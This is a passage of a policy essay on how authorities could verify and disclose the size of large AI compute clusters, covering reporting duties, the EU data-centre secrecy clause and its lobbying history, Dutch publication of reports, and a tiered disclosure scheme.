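*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes simpler physical controls. Inspectors would help monitor the entrances through which chips arrive and leave, and cameras inside would show whether anyone added, removed or modified chips. It rates joint monitoring of entrances as highly feasible in under two years and cites inspections under the START nuclear arms treaty as a precedent. At a self-built cluster, inspectors could count the chips once, then update the count by recording the chips that arrived and left.

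Both proposals are for agreements between states that may be determined to cheat. A national authority would need much less if it only wanted to know who owned the largest clusters and how powerful they were. It could start with chip sales, electricity records and occasional visits, and would not need to see the owners' models, data or code.

Cameras and meters don't help at a site nobody has found. Experts disagree about how reliably satellites would find such a site without a tip, so an authority would also need chip sales records and reports from staff.

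### Would a reporting duty bind only the honest?

A company willing to build a secret cluster would also be willing to leave it off a form, so a duty to report would not reveal the cluster. The duty would matter once someone else found it, because the authority would then have to prove only that the cluster existed and was above the threshold, not what the owner had used it for. Without the duty, the owner of an undisclosed cluster may have done nothing wrong.

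The IAEA's board used this kind of reasoning in 2011 when it found that Syria had broken its safeguards agreement by building a reactor without declaring it and failing to provide its design. The board based the finding on the missing declarations and did not need proof that Syria was making a weapon.

A false declaration also gives outsiders a fixed claim to test. In 2024, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site. Photographs from a flight commissioned to check the site showed 35 in the spring of 2025, which the Federation of American Scientists calls a clear violation. Without the permit limit, the photographs would have shown only that the site had many turbines. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. By July it had received approval for 15 permanent ones, and an October satellite image showed 12.

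Honest declarations make dishonest owners easier to find, too, because investigators can concentrate on the detected clusters that nobody has declared.

These advantages depend on a realistic chance of discovery and a penalty large enough to deter lying. The finding against Syria did not settle the case, and the agency was still taking samples at related sites in 2024. A fine as small as the Defense Production Act's would not deter the owner of a large cluster. But an owner that lied would have to make its declarations match the utility's meter readings, the chip seller's invoices and, if it was a listed company, its own statements to investors every quarter. It would also have to trust every employee and contractor who knew the truth to keep quiet.

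## Deciding who may see the declarations

Only someone who can read a declaration can check it against satellite images or an electricity bill. Whoever designs a reporting requirement must therefore decide whether declarations go to one agency, several, or everyone.

| Option | Who could check a site's figures | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone | Everything on the form, to rivals and foreign governments as well |
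| Aggregates only | Only the agency that collects the reports | Little, unless one site dominates a total |
| Access for named agencies | Those agencies, using their own records | The whole file, if someone hacks an agency or an official talks |
| Delayed release | Agencies at once, everyone else later | Figures that are already out of date |
| Short public label | Anyone, but only for the few facts on the label | Owner, rough location and rough size |

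Publishing only aggregates can still reveal the size of a single site. Suppose a small country's data centres had 40 MW of IT power in total, and the first two buildings of the sample campus then added 210 MW. Anyone could work out the size of the campus by comparing the two years' totals. The EU withholds figures for any category with fewer than three data centres, according to *EU Reporting Scheme for data centres Explained* (2024) by the industry association EUDCA, but that rule would not hide the campus if the country also had dozens of small sites.

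Removing names has the same weakness. In an industry briefing, Uptime Institute (2025) suggested that countries with a duty to publish could leave out each site's owner and location. That might hide a 2 MW data centre among hundreds of others, but readers would recognise an 840 MW campus at once.

### What the existing rules protect

The US Department of Commerce treats every answer to its surveys under the Defense Production Act as confidential. *Confidential information*, a regulation of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, implements section 705(d) of the Act and bars officials from publishing or disclosing the answers unless the bureau's head decides that withholding them is contrary to the interest of national defence. The chance that outsiders might spot a mistake would probably not justify disclosure.

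Article 5(5) of the EU regulation requires the Commission and the member state concerned to keep all of an individual data centre's figures secret. It also classes the figures as commercially sensitive under the EU laws on access to official documents and environmental information, which gives officials grounds to refuse requests for them.

Texas Senate Bill 6, as enacted, makes customer-specific or competitively sensitive information confidential and exempt from public-records requests once the grid operator, ERCOT, obtains it from a utility. This wording protects ERCOT's copy, but a city-owned utility is a public body, so its copy would need protection under another provision.

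The Netherlands does the opposite and publishes the reporting forms it receives from data centres.

| Rule | Who sees a site's figures | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| US surveys under section 705 | Commerce | Nothing about a company, unless Commerce makes the defence exception |
| EU regulation | The Commission and the site's member state | Totals and averages, with labels due from 2027 |
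| Texas Senate Bill 6 | The utility, ERCOT and the state commission | Nothing about a particular customer |
| Dutch law | The national enterprise agency and the Commission | The forms, including any blanks |

### How the secrecy clause entered EU law

The 2023 directive requires member states to make data-centre owners publish their figures, except for trade secrets. The Commission then had to write the detailed rules. Its first draft, *first phase of the establishment of a common Union rating scheme* (11 December 2023), already limited what the Commission itself would publish to totals and averages. But it had no clause making each site's figures confidential, so a journalist or campaign group could still have requested them.

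Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, wanted to keep information on individual data centres from the public. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, both warned the Commission about requests from campaign groups, and DigitalEurope also mentioned competitors. At the start of 2024 they proposed identical amendments that classed all such information as confidential.

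The Commission adopted the final regulation on 14 March 2024 and kept the proposed article almost word for word. AlgorithmWatch, working with the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that the Commission had also copied recital 12, the paragraph that justifies the secrecy.

Schmidt and Joyner (2026) made the story public on 17 April 2026 in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, working with media partners in nine countries. They had also seen an email from early 2025 in which a senior Commission figure told national authorities they were "obliged to keep confidential" each site's figures.

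The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. The December draft only partly supports this, because the ban on releasing figures on request came after the lobbying. An anonymous EU official said the Commission had received many comments on the topic and adopted a text reflecting them, "as per usual practice". Microsoft said it supported greater transparency "while protecting confidential business information". DigitalEurope did not respond.

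Whether the clause is lawful matters more than the copying, since lawmakers often borrow wording from the people they consult. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, called the clause a clear violation.

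The convention allows governments to withhold commercial secrets, but they must interpret that exception narrowly and weigh it against the public interest. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam therefore argues that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection, but Article 5(5) protects everything in advance.

In recital 12, the European Commission bases the clause on the directive's exception for trade secrets and its requirement that the database be public at an aggregated level. The exception cannot cover every figure at every site, because the directive's duty to publish would then have no effect. AlgorithmWatch points out that a delegated act is not supposed to contradict the law it implements. The aggregation requirement justifies showing only totals in the database, but it does not justify an authority's refusal to disclose one site's water use on request.

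No court appears to have ruled on the dispute. Even if a court agreed with the scholars, its ruling might make public only part of what an AI overseer would like outsiders to see. Energy and water use are plainly environmental information, but the number of accelerators in a building may not be.

On 19 May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, to "delete Microsoft's amendment", a secrecy clause, before the Commission finished revising the regulation (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The European Commission's draft revision of March 2026, *establishment of a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), had kept the clause, with an exception for whatever appears on the new public label. If the version the Commission adopted in September follows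 that draft, everything else remains secret.

### What happened when the Netherlands published the forms

EUDCA told its members in June 2024 that the directive and the regulation were hard to reconcile on the question of publication, and that each member state would have to choose between them. The Dutch government chose to publish. Uptime Institute's *Shaky start for Europe's EED legislation* (2024) reports that 29 forms covering 69 facilities were online by 5 August 2024, three weeks after the Dutch deadline.

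Outsiders soon found problems in the forms. Uptime Institute noticed that Microsoft and Google had filled in forms incompletely or incorrectly, and that another company had combined nine data centres in one report. A national total would have hidden both problems. Another group's analysis of the Dutch data also prompted the Green Web Foundation to examine Germany, where it found a "colossal gap" in reporting, according to its *An E.E.D. update*.

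According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission's internal position is that operators might stop reporting if it published each site's figures. Yet only a little over a third of eligible data centres reported in the first round, even though those figures were kept secret. The rate may not have improved since. Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, cites an official who said that only half of the 770 data centres required to report had done so in 2026. That figure is doubtful, because 770 is also the number that reported in the first round.

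The Dutch experience is a better test of the Commission's worry and partly supports it. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) found that the number of data centres with published reports rose by 24 in the second round, to 104, even though operators had seen the first forms go online. But 27% of the 104 sites, with 48% of the total floor space, gave no energy use, so the missing figures came disproportionately from large sites. Techzine's *How much energy do Microsoft and Google consume?* reports that 27 sites left crucial fields blank, all but three of them American-owned.

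Google cited business confidentiality. Microsoft said its report balanced "transparency, security, and business confidentiality". The law allowed this because companies did not at first have to supply commercially sensitive figures. Under the later Dutch rule, they must supply the figures but may mark them as sensitive. This is a sensible change for any reporting duty, because a company that objects to publication no longer has a reason to withhold the figures from the authority.

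Microsoft has since disclosed more. DutchReview's *1% of the Netherlands’ electricity is used up by Microsoft’s data centre* reports that its site near Middenmeer used 1.17 TWh in 2025, an average load of about 134 MW. All Dutch data centres together used 5.1 TWh in 2024, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Data centres consume 4.6 percent of the Netherlands’ electricity*. The site's use was equal to roughly a fifth of that total, but the total alone does not reveal this. Microsoft also publishes a spreadsheet on its Italian data centres, and its *EU Energy Efficiency Datacenter Disclosure* cites a duty under Italian law to do so. Google still refuses to publish the consumption of its two large Dutch sites.

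### Trade secrets, sabotage and stolen models

Google regards the power use of individual sites as competitively sensitive, which is reasonable, since a rival could use the figure to estimate how much computing Google has and how fast it is growing. An AI developer's future plans are even more sensitive. If the sample campus's April 2026 notice under Commerce's draft rule had been public, rivals could have adjusted their own plans months before the first buildings opened, and suppliers of chips and power equipment could have raised their prices.

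Physical security is a weaker reason to hide an address, because a saboteur can already find the largest sites on free maps. More protection is needed for the spare capacity that operators report on the EU form, which covers a site's electrical and cooling systems from the high-voltage supply down to the rack. Publishing these figures would show an attacker which sites a single failure could shut down. They tell an AI overseer almost nothing, so keeping them secret would barely hinder oversight.

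The case for secrecy is much stronger for information about model security. A description of how a developer protects its model weights would help thieves, and the results of red-team tests could teach people how to misuse a model. Restricting access to one agency reduces these dangers, but a file of every developer's security arrangements would attract spies. The agency could avoid holding such a file by sending inspectors to read the most sensitive documents at each developer's offices.

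Secrecy also causes problems inside government. Techzine, citing the newspaper NRC, reports that officials in the province of North Holland had to plan a high-voltage line and a substation beside the Middenmeer data centres without knowing how much power the sites used. The grid operators knew, and Fieke Jansen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues that they could share the figures if the government asked, but that the political will is missing. An AI authority could have the same problem if the law did not name it among the agencies with access.

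Tenants can also keep their landlords from reporting. Colocation companies told Uptime Institute that at least two very large cloud companies had instructed them to treat all reporting data as confidential for buildings where the cloud company was the only tenant. Other customers refused to provide figures on their machines because the law didn't require them to. Uptime Institute therefore wants the owners of the machines to report directly to the EU database. For a cluster spread over several landlords' buildings, as part of Meta's Prometheus is, direct reporting would also put the developer's name on record.

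Publishing the declarations would also make open-source detection more accurate. If Epoch AI knew the true IT power of a few dozen more sites, it could correct its cooling model and apply the corrected model to undeclared sites, including those in other countries.

### How much is left to hide

By April 2027, an outsider could know where the sample campus is, probably who owns it, and that its IT power is likely between 600 and 1,176 MW. Keeping the declaration confidential would hide the exact figure of 840 MW, the number and type of chips, their use, the owner's plans and the security arrangements. Some owners disclose even total power. SpaceX put it in a stock-market filing, and Oracle announced it for Abilene.

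Keeping declarations secret protects the owners of smaller clusters more, because some clusters above the US reporting threshold are too small to be included in Epoch AI's database. Publishing the declarations would reveal many of these clusters to the public for the first time. Their owners would lose privacy, but outsiders would also learn the most from these declarations.

For the largest clusters, confidentiality mainly determines who gets the more precise figure. The agency would know that the sample campus had 840 MW, while a town council planning its water supply, a foreign government or a member of parliament would still have only Epoch AI's range. If the owner had falsely declared 420 MW, only the agency could notice that this conflicted with the range, and it might not have the staff to check. Employees who knew the true figure would have no public statement to contradict. Legislators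 would also struggle to judge whether the reporting duty worked, as they do with Commerce's 2024 survey.

### Giving different readers different facts

An authority doesn't have to choose one level of secrecy for the whole form. For a self-built cluster, it could divide the answers like this:

| Fact | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, municipality, size band, opening month | Everyone | When the site opens |
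| Exact IT power, number and type of chips | The AI authority, then everyone | At once for the authority, after a year for everyone else |
| Main users, and the split between training and serving | The AI authority and other named agencies | At once |
| Planned expansions | The AI authority and grid planners | At once, with publication after opening |
| Security measures, spare capacity, dangerous test results | A few named officials | Only when needed, and never published |

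Publishing a figure a year late would remove much of its commercial value, because the largest sites grow so fast. The sample campus's figure for October 2026, 5 × 10^20 operations per second, would come out when the campus had four times that capacity. Outsiders could still use it to check the owner's honesty and improve their own estimates.

The delay would also make it harder for outsiders to copy from the declarations, and such copying would distort any estimate of how many clusters are on neither list. Publishing a cluster's municipality when it opens would still reveal new sites, so the authority should obtain the outsiders' list just before each release. EU reports already arrive so late that they would hardly need an extra delay.

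The EU's new label is close to the first row of the table. The March draft of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026) includes the operator, region, opening month and size category on the label, but not energy use or exact IT power. The sample campus would be in the same top size category as data centres with an eightieth of its power. Adding bands that start at 100 and 500 MW would fix this, and would reveal little about the largest sites that people couldn't learn by counting the cooling units.
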